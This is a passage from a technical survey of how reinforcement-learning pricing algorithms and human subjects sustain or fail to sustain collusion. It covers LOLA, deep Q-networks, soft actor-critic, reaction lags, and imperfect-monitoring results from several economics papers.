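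In the example, let $\theta_A=r$ and $\theta_B=q$, starting from $r=0$ and $q=0.5$, with profits measured as a discounted weekly average. The ordinary gradient is −0.45, so a learner that used only this term would reduce $r$. Raising $r$ increases B's gradient by 3.6 per unit, and B's high price is worth 4 to A, so the extra term is $14.4\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the total is $-0.45+1.44=0.99$, and A begins to reciprocate. Without memory, the extra term would be zero because A could not change B's incentive to charge the high price.

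In the experiments, pairs of LOLA learners had an average payoff of −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with 81 percent probability. When they had to estimate the gradients from samples of play, their average payoff was −1.17. Ordinary learners do not settle on tit-for-tat, but LOLA learners have an incentive to keep retaliating because retaliation affects the rival's next update.

The next table gives the average payoff per round of the player in each row.

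| | Rival is an ordinary learner | Rival uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A player gains by switching to LOLA, whichever method its rival uses. But a learner that went one step further and assumed its rival was using LOLA earned −1.17 against a LOLA learner, less than the −1.04 it would have earned with LOLA itself.

LOLA needs the rival's policy parameters, or an estimate of them from the rival's behaviour. Foerster and colleagues tested both versions in a game where two players collect red and blue coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. About 80 percent of the coins LOLA learners collected were their own colour when they had access to the parameters, and about 60 percent when they used estimates. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

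LOLA also treats the other player as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when both players use LOLA.

### Learning how a rival adapts

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that requires neither the rival's parameters nor its learning rule. The policy receives a history long enough to cover several of the rival's updates, so it can learn from experience how its actions change the rival's later behaviour.

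Against ordinary learners, such policies learned extortion, which makes cooperation the rival's best choice but leaves the rival little of the benefit. In the running game, suppose A always goes low after B goes low, and goes high 30 percent of the time after B goes high. Then $r$ is 0.3, just above the threshold, so if B were an ordinary learner, it would learn to go high every week. A would average 4.7 and B only 1.2, the same lopsided split that the folk theorem allows.

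When two extortionate learners met, they moved towards cooperation. Each rival's responses made high prices slightly profitable on balance, so each learner gained by pricing high more often. But extortionate learners trained only against each other never escaped mutual defection. Cooperation emerged when the group also included ordinary learners, because the others could see them adjust and learned that their own actions had lasting effects.

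This account also explains a limit of LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA learners cooperated when they looked only a few of the rival's updates ahead, but tried to extort each other and earned little when they looked many updates ahead.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation with simpler training. Their agents played 100-round games and could base each action on the game's entire history so far. An agent faced another learner in half of the games and a fixed one-period-memory policy with randomly drawn probabilities in the other half, without being told which kind of opponent it had.

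To do well against such varied opponents, the agents had to identify each opponent during the game and adapt to it. This made them open to extortion, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of one learned to take the larger share. Two extortionate agents trained against each other then moved towards cooperation, but with one of the two learning methods some pairs later collapsed into defection.

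Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the need to identify the opponent. Agents ended up defecting when they were told the opponent's identity at the start of the game, and also when they trained only against another learner.

LOLA learners are not independent learners, since they model how their rivals update. Meulemans and colleagues' agents learn such a model instead of starting with one. Weis and colleagues' agents are a borderline case. In the simpler of the two training methods, each agent updates its weights only from its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment, as an independent learner does. But the trained policy infers the opponent's strategy during a game and adapts to it. Its cooperation also depends on the opponents the designers chose. A firm that trained pricing software against many different simulated rivals might create similar conditions,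 but these experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, not a market.

### Deep Q-networks and the number of sellers

Most work on deep learning in price competition has used independent learners. An early example, *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* (Hettich, 2021), placed deep Q-networks in Calvano and colleagues' market. Like a tabular Q-learner, a deep Q-network estimates Q-values and explores at random, but Hettich's used 1,647 weights instead of a table of 3,375 values. A third seller adds only 32 weights to the network but makes the table 15 times as large. The network also learns from random samples of recent experiences stored in a replay buffer.

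Prices began to rise after about 20,000 periods, and the profit index averaged 0.63 at the end of 100,000-period runs. Hettich's own Q-tables reached 0.67 but needed runs of a million periods. When Hettich forced one trained seller down to the static Nash price, its rival also cut its price, and both returned close to their earlier prices within about five periods.

The index was only 0.30 with three sellers, fell below 0.20 with more, and reached roughly zero by seven. Larger networks and runs five times as long did not raise it much. Giving each seller the average, lowest and highest of last period's prices, instead of the full list, raised it to 0.57 with three sellers, 0.36 with four and 0.27 with five. So at least part of the drop came from the difficulty of processing many rivals' prices, not from the greater temptation to undercut.

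### Soft actor-critic

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more recent method, soft actor-critic, in the same market with two sellers. Like Possnig's learners, each seller has a critic to value prices and an actor to choose them, but Possnig's convergence theorem does not cover this method. The actor uses last period's prices to set an average price and a spread around it, so sellers can choose any price in the permitted range instead of one of 15.

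The method also controls exploration differently. The program must keep a set average level of randomness in its prices, but it can learn to vary them less in familiar states and more in uncertain ones. The program maximises average profit, which avoids the implausibly heavy discounting of distant profits in the Q-learning experiments.

Frick's sellers reached prices above the static Nash level within about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-tables. If prices changed hourly, 50,000 periods would still take almost six years. The prices were also much lower than those the Q-tables had reached. Across 100 runs, the profit index ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.30, against 0.85 in Calvano and colleagues' representative experiment. The average was also below the 0.40 that Frick gives as a benchmark for uniform pricing, so on its own it is weak evidence that the sellers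 had learned to collude.

Frick therefore ran an impulse-response test, forcing one seller to charge the price that maximized its one-period profit. In 36 percent of these tests, the deviation was unprofitable. The rival cut its price for one period, and both sellers then raised their prices gradually. In one representative pair, the sellers returned to the high price after a small cut but stayed near the static Nash price after a large one.

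In the other 64 percent of tests, deviating was profitable, typically by a few hundredths of a percent or less. Some of these rivals retaliated, but too weakly to remove the gain. The small gains do not show that the rival's response almost deterred the deviation, because the gain would be small even if the rival ignored the price cut. At an index of 0.30, two sellers charging the same price would charge about 1.56, and the best one-period cut would raise profit by only about 1 percent. Frick averages this gain over 100 periods, which reduces it to about 0.01 percent.

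The share of unprofitable deviations is similarly weak evidence of punishment. It was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the static Nash level and sellers had little to gain from undercutting. It fell to 29 percent at 30,000 periods, then rose to 36 percent as some sellers learned to punish. The price paths after a forced cut are better evidence.

Frick also repeated the forced price for five periods in the cases where a single period had been unprofitable, and 83 percent of those deviations remained unprofitable. This five-period test is stronger than the usual one-period test but weaker than Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculation of the best full plan. With three sellers, the average index was about 0.25, and 30 percent of sessions passed the one-period test.

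### Tables and deep learners in three markets

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared Q-tables with two deep methods, the deep Q-network and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The deep Q-network is off-policy, which means it can learn from experience gathered under its earlier policies. PPO is an on-policy policy-gradient method. It learns only from recent play under its current policy and limits how far that policy can change in one update.

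Besides Calvano and colleagues' logit market, they used two markets with identical products, no production costs and total demand of $1-p$. In both of these markets the cheaper seller makes all the sales, but in one of them it can sell no more than 0.6 units. All the programs chose from 15 prices. The Q-tables trained for a million periods and the deep learners for 100,000, with 20 runs each. The approximate profit indices, for two sellers using the same method, were:

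| | Logit market | Identical products | Identical products, limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-table** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Deep Q-network** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **PPO** | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

The Q-tables charged high prices in every market. The deep learners probably competed even more than their scores suggest, because the price grid can raise the index even under static Nash play. In the logit market, rounding alone could give an index of 0.12. In the other two markets, the lowest price above zero is 1/14. If both sellers charge it, neither can gain by changing only its own price, and the index is about 0.27. With limited capacity, a price of 2/14 is also a static Nash equilibrium, with an index of 0.49, since a seller that undercuts it can't serve all the buyers it attracts. None of the deep learners' scores is clearly above what static Nash play could produce on this grid.

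The Q-tables' score of 0.5 in the limited-capacity market is also no higher than that, but their prices clustered near the monopoly price, which static Nash play would not explain.

### What pushes prices up or down

Whether learners use a table or a network does not determine which outcome they reach. In the logit market, Hettich's deep Q-networks reached an index of 0.63, and those of Deng and colleagues reached about 0.1. The results for PPO conflict even more. Frick reports that it reached an index above 0.80 within about 5,000 periods by pricing high whatever the rival did, while Deng and colleagues found an index near zero after 100,000 periods. The two PPO results may differ because high prices may collapse with longer training if undercutting goes unpunished, or because the studies used different settings.

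Deng and colleagues attribute the deep Q-network's low prices partly to its replay buffer, because learning from randomly chosen past experiences makes it harder to settle on a high price. The buffer can't be the whole explanation, since PPO doesn't have one and scored even lower in the logit market, while Hettich and Frick both obtained higher prices with a replay buffer.

The size of the buffer may matter more than its presence. Hettich tried buffers of 500 to 10,000 experiences. With small buffers, the record of the rival's behaviour changed too quickly for the program to learn the rival's strategy, and profits stayed near the static Nash level. With buffers above 5,000 and a suitable learning rate, profits matched those of Q-tables. Frick's buffer held 100,000 experiences, more than a whole run generates. Exploration seems to have a similar effect. Hettich's sellers cut their prices while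 both were experimenting heavily and raised them as they experimented less. These results suggest that programs are more likely to reach high prices, rather than static Nash play, when their picture of the rival changes slowly.

Sellers that learn at different speeds are less likely to share the benefits of high prices. Over 100,000 periods, Hettich's deep Q-network undercut a Q-table and earned more than the monopoly profit, while the Q-table earned roughly the static Nash profit. After a million periods, the Q-table had caught up and both kept prices high. Deng and colleagues found a similar split when they paired new deep learners with a pre-trained Q-table that no longer learned. The Q-table charged about 1.75 to 1.80 and the deep learners about 1.60, all above the static Nash price of 1.473.

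Differences in tuning may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Hettich searched for a buffer size and learning rate that worked well, and Frick ran a random search over settings. Deng and colleagues used the same network design for all their deep learners instead of tuning each one. Firms would presumably tune their software for profit, which could lead them to settings that favour high prices, although each firm controls only its own program.

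## How the speed of monitoring changes the stability of collusion

In most of the simulations so far, a period has no fixed length. The programs would learn the same prices whether it lasted a second or a month. In a real market the length matters because it determines how long an undercutter can profit before its rivals respond. This delay, the reaction lag $D$, includes the time rivals need to notice the lower price and the time they need to change their own.

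### The reaction lag under perfect monitoring

Suppose that sellers see each other's prices exactly and discount future profits at a continuous interest rate $r$ per year. Profit that arrives $D$ years from now has a weight of $e^{-rD}$, so this is the discount factor for sellers who can respond every $D$ years. Substituting it into the condition for grim trigger gives

$$e^{-rD}\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D\le\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{T-P}{T-R}.$$

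In the running game, the logarithm is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, grim trigger deters undercutting as long as the sellers respond within about 14 years. Pavlov, which punishes for only one period, deters it if periods last no more than 11 years.

Undercutting is more tempting when there are more sellers. Suppose ten sellers of an identical good share the market at the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts slightly takes all the sales and earns almost ten times as much until the others respond. Their response is a price war that leaves no profit. Collusion is then stable only if the lag before they respond is at most $\ln(10/9)/0.1$, or about one year. With daily responses, the same formula implies that collusion could be stable with up to about 3,650 sellers.

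By this measure, most markets were fast enough for collusion long before firms had pricing software. If rivals' prices are visible, repricing every minute instead of every day barely changes whether punishment can deter undercutting. Speed could matter more where secret discounts used to go unnoticed for years. It might also influence whether sellers start to collude, which the formula does not cover.

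### Discounting per period and discounting in clock time

Designers of learning algorithms usually set the discount factor per period, not per year. Suppose a program changes its price every half hour and has a discount factor of 0.99. A year contains 17,520 half hours, so profit a year from now has a weight of

$$0.99^{17{,}520}\approx 3\times10^{-77}.$$

A firm with an interest rate of 10 percent a year would instead use a discount factor of about 0.9999943 per half hour.

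If the firm speeds up the program to one price change a minute but leaves the discount factor at 0.99, the learning problem stays the same. The gain from undercutting for one period is as large as before relative to the punishment that follows, and the program only finishes training in less calendar time. A simulation therefore can't show how faster reactions affect the incentive to undercut unless the experimenter raises the discount factor as the periods get shorter.

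A discount factor very close to 1 can also make the loss from undercutting hard to detect. In the running game, undercutting a Pavlov rival once reduces a seller's total by $3\delta-1$, which is 1.7 at $\delta=0.9$ and never more than 2. The total from cooperating grows from 40 to about 700,000 at $\delta=0.9999943$, so the loss shrinks from 4 percent of the total to about 0.0003 percent. A Q-learner then has to detect a difference of 2 between two estimates of about 700,000, and even small errors in those estimates could hide it.

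### How people respond to faster reactions

In the early 1990s, US airlines began using a computer system, ATPCO, that let them change fares quickly and monitor their rivals' fares. The US Department of Justice concluded that the system had helped airlines keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) cite this case as a reason to test whether quick reactions encourage cooperation.

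Students played 60-second games of the prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs, with a new partner in each game. Some could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw the other player's switches immediately. Others made eight decisions per game, one every 7.5 seconds, and a third group made only one decision per game. The length of the game and the potential earnings were the same for everyone.

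Two cooperators earned 10 each, and a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. Friedman and Oprea varied the other two payoffs. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, once behaviour had settled.

| Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff for joint defection | One decision | Eight decisions | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0% | 75% | 93% |
| 18 | 4 | 0% | 50% | 89% |
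| 14 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| 18 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| All games | | 0% | 25% | 89% |

In follow-up sessions with the payoffs in the second row, the same students played games with between two and 60 decisions each. Cooperation never became established with two or four decisions. It rose steadily as decisions became more frequent, and with 60 it was close to the level in continuous play.

The reaction-lag formula cannot explain these results, because the students knew when each game would end. By backward induction, they should have defected throughout. Friedman and Oprea's explanation is that players will accept a small loss. Suppose that in the running game A plans to cooperate until B defects. If A had known B's plan, it would have defected one reaction lag earlier. By waiting, A misses a gain of 1 (5 instead of 4) during that lag, and then earns 0 instead of 1 during the next lag, before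 it can respond. If $\tau$ is the lag as a share of the whole game, the total loss is

$$(5-4)\,\tau+(1-0)\,\tau=2\tau.$$

The loss does not depend on when B defects. In the continuous games, the median player took 0.62 seconds to respond to a defection, so $\tau$ was about 0.01. At that speed, the loss in the running game would be at most 0.02 out of 4. With eight decisions, it would be 0.25. A player who defects much too early loses far more, because they then earn 1 instead of 4 for a large part of the game.

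The students' behaviour fits this account. Of the pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation, 95 percent reached it, typically within three seconds. When a pair's cooperation finally broke down, it was usually in the last three seconds. Friedman and Oprea also derived a formula in which cooperation falls in proportion to the lag. With eight decisions and the payoffs in the second row, it predicts 47 percent cooperation, against the 50 percent observed. But the formula describes only one group of the game's many approximate equilibria.

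### When more frequent pricing lowers prices

Results are less uniform in experiments with a wider choice of prices. Tam (2023), in *Price Setting Rules and Competition*, examined a rule in Western Australia that makes petrol stations commit to each day's price in advance. One experiment, with 279 participants, used markets of three sellers who chose prices from 1 to 7. The static Nash price was 2 and the price that maximised joint profit was 6. Some sellers set one price per period and others set four.

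Four price changes should make collusion easier to sustain, because rivals can retaliate within the same period. They lower the discount factor that grim trigger requires from 0.63 to 0.30. Yet the sellers charged less:

| Discount factor | Average price, one change per period | Average price, four changes per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 2.26 | 1.86 |
| 0.56 | 2.29 | 2.16 |

With four changes, the sellers undercut each other during each period and raised their prices again at the start of the next. Tam concludes that more chances to change prices gave them more chances to undercut. The effect on prices was modest, and every average was close to the static Nash price. Tam chose the lower discount factor to make collusion equally attractive in two of the four cases, whose average prices were 2.26 and 2.16. The difference between these two averages is small compared with the variation between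 groups.

In another experiment, two sellers competed in real time for an hour. Prices were higher when the sellers could change them at any moment than when all prices updated together every 20 seconds. To test whether the shorter reaction lag was responsible, Tam shortened the interval to 2.5 seconds. Prices barely changed and did not move towards the higher level.

These intervals were very short relative to the game. Twenty seconds is 1/180 of an hour, while the one-second intervals that brought cooperation close to the continuous level in Friedman and Oprea's games were 1/60 of the total. The reaction lag therefore seems unlikely to explain the higher prices in Tam's continuous market. Tam suggests that every scheduled update prompted the human sellers to reconsider their prices, which often started a price war. Software may not react this way.

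### Fast algorithms as temporary commitments

A firm's software may change prices every second while the firm revises the software only a few times a year. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, show that this combination can make collusion hard to avoid.

In their model, each of two sellers chooses a rule that sets its price based on its rival's current price. The rules react so quickly that customers effectively see only the prices at which the two rules settle. Opportunities to replace a rule arrive at random, on average $\mu$ times a year for each seller. The effective discount factor is

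$$\beta=\frac{\mu}{r+\mu},$$

which is about 0.99 with five revisions a year and an interest rate of 5 percent.

With two prices, there are only four rules: always high, always low, match the rival's price, and do the opposite. Suppose that seller A in the running game always charges the low price. B then earns 1 whether it also always charges the low price or matches A. But if B matches, A has a better option at its next revision. It can adopt the matching rule too and begin with a high price, so that both sellers earn 4. B's expected average payoff at $\beta=0.99$ is therefore

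$$0.01\times1+0.99\times4=3.97.$$

B would therefore rather match than always charge the low price, so a permanent price war is not an equilibrium here, although it always is in the ordinary repeated game. Lamba and Zhuk's theorem implies that both sellers in the running game end up charging the high price at every value of $\beta$. With some other payoffs, they can instead take turns undercutting each other.

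The matching rule is tit-for-tat, which is not subgame perfect in the ordinary repeated game. The threat to match is credible here because the seller has already delegated its pricing to the software and can't reconsider until the next revision. The rival knows that the software will match any price cut too quickly for the cut to be profitable.

Lamba and Zhuk prove that, with more than two prices, both sellers earn at least the static Nash profit, and at least one eventually earns close to half the monopoly profit or more. They assume that a seller can work out its rival's rule at almost no cost by quickly trying every price, and that it considers only the rival's current rule when choosing a new one. Without the second assumption, there are many more equilibria, including some with conflict. The sellers also choose their rules with full knowledge of the payoffs, so they are not independent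 learners.

### Faster decisions with noisy signals

In all these models and experiments, sellers can see what their rivals do, but in many markets they can't, because firms negotiate discounts privately or only the overall market price is public. Low sales might then mean that a rival has cheated or only that demand was weak, so a seller that retaliates may start a price war by mistake.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which players cannot change their actions, and a shorter delay before players receive accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, the three changes are equivalent. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder when the interest rate is low.

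Shorter periods are a problem for collusion because each decision rests on less evidence. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that how much this matters depends on the kind of evidence. Pearce and colleagues considered signals that arrive one at a time, either good news, which is more frequent when players cooperate, or bad news, which is more frequent when someone defects.

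Suppose both sellers in the running game hear about large orders at the full price. On average, two such orders arrive per week if both sellers charge the high price, but only one if a seller secretly undercuts. If the sellers make a decision every $D$ weeks, the strongest evidence of cheating is a $D$-week period without such orders. Cheating makes such a period $L=e^D$ times as likely.

The sellers can deter cheating by starting a permanent price war after some of these periods. To cancel the gain of 1 from undercutting, cheating has to raise the expected cost of price wars by 1. Since honest sellers also experience periods without orders, they bear an expected cost of $1/(L-1)$. Their average payoff is therefore

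$$4-\frac{1}{L-1}.$$

| Time between decisions | $L$ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7.4 | 3.84 |
| One week | 2.7 | 3.42 |
| Half a week | 1.6 | 2.46 |
| Two days | 1.3 | 1 (collusion fails) |

With a decision every two days, quiet periods are so common that the sellers do no better than in a permanent price war. Lowering the interest rate would not help, because the formula does not include an interest rate.

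Now suppose the signals are rumours of secret discounts, which arrive on average once a week if both sellers are honest and twice a week if one cheats. However short the period, a rumour is about twice as likely when someone is cheating, so the sellers can keep an average payoff of about 3 by starting a price war after a small fraction of rumours. But faster decisions still reduce their payoff. If they decided weekly and the interest rate were 10 percent a year, they could wait for at least eight rumours in a single week before starting a price war, and would earn about 3.98.

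### Why continuous noise can rule out collusion

Sannikov and Skrzypacz study two firms that produce an identical good and choose quantities. They prove that collusion becomes impossible when three conditions hold:

- New, noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- The firms can respond to it quickly.
- The information depends only on total output, so it does not reveal which firm overproduced.

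As the time between decisions approaches zero, the most the firms can earn in equilibrium falls to the static Nash profit. This holds even if they treat each other unequally or pay each other. The proof covers strategies without deliberate randomisation, though Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that the result extends further.

Halving the time $D$ between decisions roughly halves the gain from cheating once, but it also makes cheating harder to detect. The firms judge each other by the average price since the last decision, and its random variation has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$. As $D$ shrinks, this noise hides the effect of cheating, so to deter it the firms have to react to price drops that are quite common under honest play. The probability of a false alarm at each decision falls more slowly than $D$, so false alarms become more frequent over a year, until the price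 wars they trigger wipe out the gains from colluding.

The firms cannot solve this by agreeing to review prices only once a month, because each would watch the price in the meantime. After a few weeks of high prices, a price war at the end of the month would be unlikely, and a firm could safely overproduce. Its rival would expect this and overproduce too.

Payments between firms don't sustain collusion either. If a low price triggers a payment from firm 1 to firm 2, firm 1 has a reason to hold back output, but firm 2 has a reason to overproduce and push the price down.

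Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate the problem with a cartel that produced lysine, an amino acid. Its members first agreed on a target price, but when the price fell, they could not tell who was responsible. They later had a trade association collect each firm's output, which gave them monthly totals for individual firms instead of a continuous stream of information. A firm that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from the others.

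### A worked example with an intermediate best speed

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*, built a small version of this market for the laboratory. Each of two sellers produces 3 or 4 units. The price is 12 minus total output, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.3. After a fixed cost of 16, the expected profits per period are:

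| | Rival produces 3 | Rival produces 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Produce 3** | 2 | −1 |
| **Produce 4** | 4 | 0 |

The sellers see the price but not each other's output, and they can change their output only every $D$ periods. The interest rate is 0.1 per period. Suppose that they both produce 3 units until the average price over a block of $D$ periods falls below some cutoff, and then both produce 4 forever. Let $p$ be the probability that this happens after a block of honest play, and $q$ the probability after a block in which one seller cheated. With $\delta=e^{-rD}$, the average payoff from colluding is

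$$V=\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-\delta(1-p)}.$$

Cheating for one block earns an extra 2 per period but raises the probability of losing $V$ by $q-p$. It is unprofitable if

$$2(1-\delta)\le\delta(q-p)V.$$

Substituting for $V$ and rearranging gives

$$q-2p\ge\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}=e^{rD}-1.$$

The false-alarm probability $p$ counts twice because false alarms make it harder to single out a cheater for punishment and also reduce the value of the collusion that a cheater stands to lose.

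The average price over a block has a mean of 6 under honest play and 5 if one seller cheats, with a standard deviation of $1.3/\sqrt D$. The next table uses the cutoff that maximizes $q-2p$.

| $D$ | Cutoff | $p$ | $q$ | $q-2p$ | Required | Highest workable interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.33 | 9.9% | 30.3% | 0.104 | 0.105 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 11.9% | 46.3% | 0.225 | 0.221 | 10.2% |
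| 3 | 5.11 | 11.8% | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.350 | 9.3% |

Only $D=2$ meets the requirement. At $D=1$ the sellers have too little evidence, and at $D=3$ a cheater profits for too long. With perfect monitoring, all three would work, since $p$ would be 0, $q$ would be 1, and $D$ could be as long as 6.9 periods. Deciding ten times per period would be far worse than any of these, because $q-2p$ could be at most 0.0002 when at least 0.010 is required.

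Bigoni and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their appendix and give workable cutoffs between 4.758 and 5.060 for $D=2$. That range matches a discount factor rounded to 0.82, which was also the probability that the laboratory game continued. The exact value, $e^{-0.2}$, narrows the range to about 4.79 to 5.03. Even at the lowest workable cutoff, about 9 percent of honest blocks end in a price war, and the sellers average about 1.4 instead of 2.

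The last column of the table shows how close the three cases are. At an interest rate of 9.9 percent instead of 10, collusion would also be barely possible at $D=1$. The theory predicts different outcomes on either side of the threshold, although the sellers' incentives are almost the same.

### What happened in the laboratory

Bigoni and colleagues had participants play seven of these games, each with a new partner. After every block, a random draw determined whether the game continued. In half the sessions, the partners could first exchange written messages for two minutes.

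| $D$ | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages | Initial cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 70% | 2.9 periods |
| 2 | 24% | 74% | 5.9 periods |
| 3 | 23% | 66% | 3.1 periods |

Without messages, cooperation was low at every speed, and the small differences between speeds were not statistically significant. This is consistent with the theory, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium at $D=2$, and the players may have failed to coordinate on anything better. They reacted much as the theory assumes, tending to stop cooperating after low prices and not to resume after high ones.

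Messages roughly tripled cooperation, and initial cooperation lasted longest at $D=2$. By chance, the games at $D=2$ also ran longer, which gave cooperation more time to last. After Bigoni and colleagues adjusted for this, initial cooperation at $D=2$ no longer lasted significantly longer than at $D=1$, and the difference from $D=3$ was only weakly significant. With the same adjustment, the overall rate of cooperation was 11 to 13 percentage points higher at $D=2$ than at the other speeds.

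The messages suggest that the players understood the problem of false alarms. At $D=1$, 18.5 percent of conversations included a plea for leniency after a low price, compared with 9.5 percent at $D=2$ and 4.8 percent at $D=3$. One player wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". At $D=1$ and $D=2$, pairs that discussed leniency cooperated longer.

Messages increased cooperation even at the two speeds where no collusive equilibrium exists, so they did more than help players choose between equilibria. The sessions without messages are the relevant ones for tacit collusion, and speed made no clear difference in them. Bigoni and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives may have been too similar to produce a strong effect, and the interest rates in the table support that explanation.

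### How patience and information limit collusion

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a general limit on collusion with imperfect monitoring. In any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, the gain from a deviation satisfies

$$\text{gain}\le\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times\text{detectability}\times\text{payoff variance}}.$$

The gain is the short-run profit from deviating, averaged over the whole game. The payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies in the course of the game. It matters because players can only reward and punish each other by making future payoffs vary. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the possible signals. If a signal $y$ has probability $p(y)$ under honest play and $q(y)$ after a deviation, detectability is

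$$\chi^2=\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{p(y)-q(y)}{p(y)}\right)^2.$$

It is zero if the deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The limit applies whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects them all and advises the players.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation pays 1, joint defection 0, defecting alone 2 and cooperating alone −1. A separate signal reports each player's action and is correct with probability $\pi$. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the players' average payoff cannot exceed the larger of one half and

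$$1-\frac15\times\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\times\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{(2\pi-1)^2}.$$

If the signals are correct 60 percent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.9, the maximum is 0.87. If they are correct only 51 percent of the time, the maximum is 0.5 even at $\delta=0.99$, and the players need a discount factor of about 0.999 to raise it to 0.87. The less accurate signals reduce detectability by a factor of about 100, so the players have to be about 100 times as patient to reach the same maximum.

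Very fast decisions are a special case in Bigoni and colleagues' market. The general limit does not rule out collusion at that speed, although Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theorem does. The detectability of cheating in this market is $e^{D/1.69}-1$, where 1.69 is the variance of the price noise. The ratio of detectability to $(1-\delta)/\delta$ is 10.2 at $D=2$, 7.7 at $D=1$ and 6.1 at $D=0.1$, and it never falls below 5.9. When periods are very short, each decision brings less information, but the discounting of the punishment shrinks in the same proportion.

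Sugaya and Wolitzky describe very frequent decisions as an edge case between the conditions under which they can prove that cooperation is impossible and those under which they can prove that it is possible, so the outcome depends on the details of the signals. In their example with very frequent decisions, each player's action has a separate noisy signal, which gives the players evidence about who deviated. Cooperation can then survive at any speed if the players are patient enough. To earn 90 percent of the payoff from full cooperation, they need a ratio of detectability to $1-\delta$ of at least 2, and a ratio of 339 is enough. Firms that see only a market price have no evidence about who deviated, because the price depends on their total output.

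## Learners facing noisy signals and unsynchronized updates

Most of the simulated sellers described so far see their rivals' exact prices and change their own at the same time as their rivals, but real sellers often do neither. A seller that misreads the market may start a price war by mistake, and sellers that reprice at different times may struggle to coordinate. The theory of imperfect monitoring assumes that players already know the game, so experiments are needed to show how trial-and-error learners behave under these conditions.

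### Q-learners that see only the market price

Edward Green and Robert Porter published the classic model of collusion with noisy information in 1984. Firms choose quantities and see only the market price, which also depends on random demand. They hold output down as long as the price stays above a threshold. When it falls below, they start a price war for a limited time and then return to low output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms have to fight it anyway, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

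*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) puts two Q-learners in such a market. Production is free. The price is 290 minus total output when demand is weak and 310 minus total output when demand is strong, and the two are equally likely. In the static Nash equilibrium, each seller produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average. Joint profit is highest when each produces 75 and earns 11,250 on average. The sellers choose from 15 outputs between 70 and 105, and each remembers only the last market price. If that price was 130, both may have produced 80 while demand was weak, or one may have produced 80 and the other 100 while demand was strong.

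To separate the effect of noise from the effect of limited information, the team also ran versions with constant demand and versions in which the sellers saw each other's outputs. These are the average profit indices over 1,000 runs:

| What sellers remember | Constant demand | Two demand levels | Five demand levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Only the price | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

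In the last column, demand varied between 250 and 350 and the sellers had 27 outputs to choose from. Calzolari and colleagues compare how far the index falls in each row when demand becomes random, and measure the harm from imperfect monitoring as the extra fall in the second row. The difference is about 9 percentage points with two demand levels and 17 to 18 with five. The estimate for five levels is less certain because the constant-demand results seem to come from the market with 15 outputs.

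When demand was constant, sellers that saw only the price earned more than sellers that saw both outputs. Their Q-tables had 555 entries instead of 3,375, so they learned more about each entry from the same amount of exploration. Simpler strategies may also be easier to coordinate. A regulator that hid rivals' individual choices from pricing software could therefore make collusion easier if the remaining data were still accurate.

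### Price wars that fade

Q-learners that remember only the last price can't follow Green and Porter's strategy, because they can't count the periods of a price war. The war would never end, because it keeps the price below the threshold. Calzolari and colleagues averaged the final strategies from all their runs and found that sellers produced more the lower the last price was, but the increase was small enough for the price to recover.

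Under one invented rule of this kind, each seller produces 90 units if the last price was 120, plus one unit for every 4 that the price fell below 120. Demand is normally 300 but drops to 280 for one period.

| Period | Output of each seller | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | 90 | 100 |
| One period later | 95 | 110 |
| Two periods later | 92.5 | 115 |
| Three periods later | 91.25 | 117.5 |

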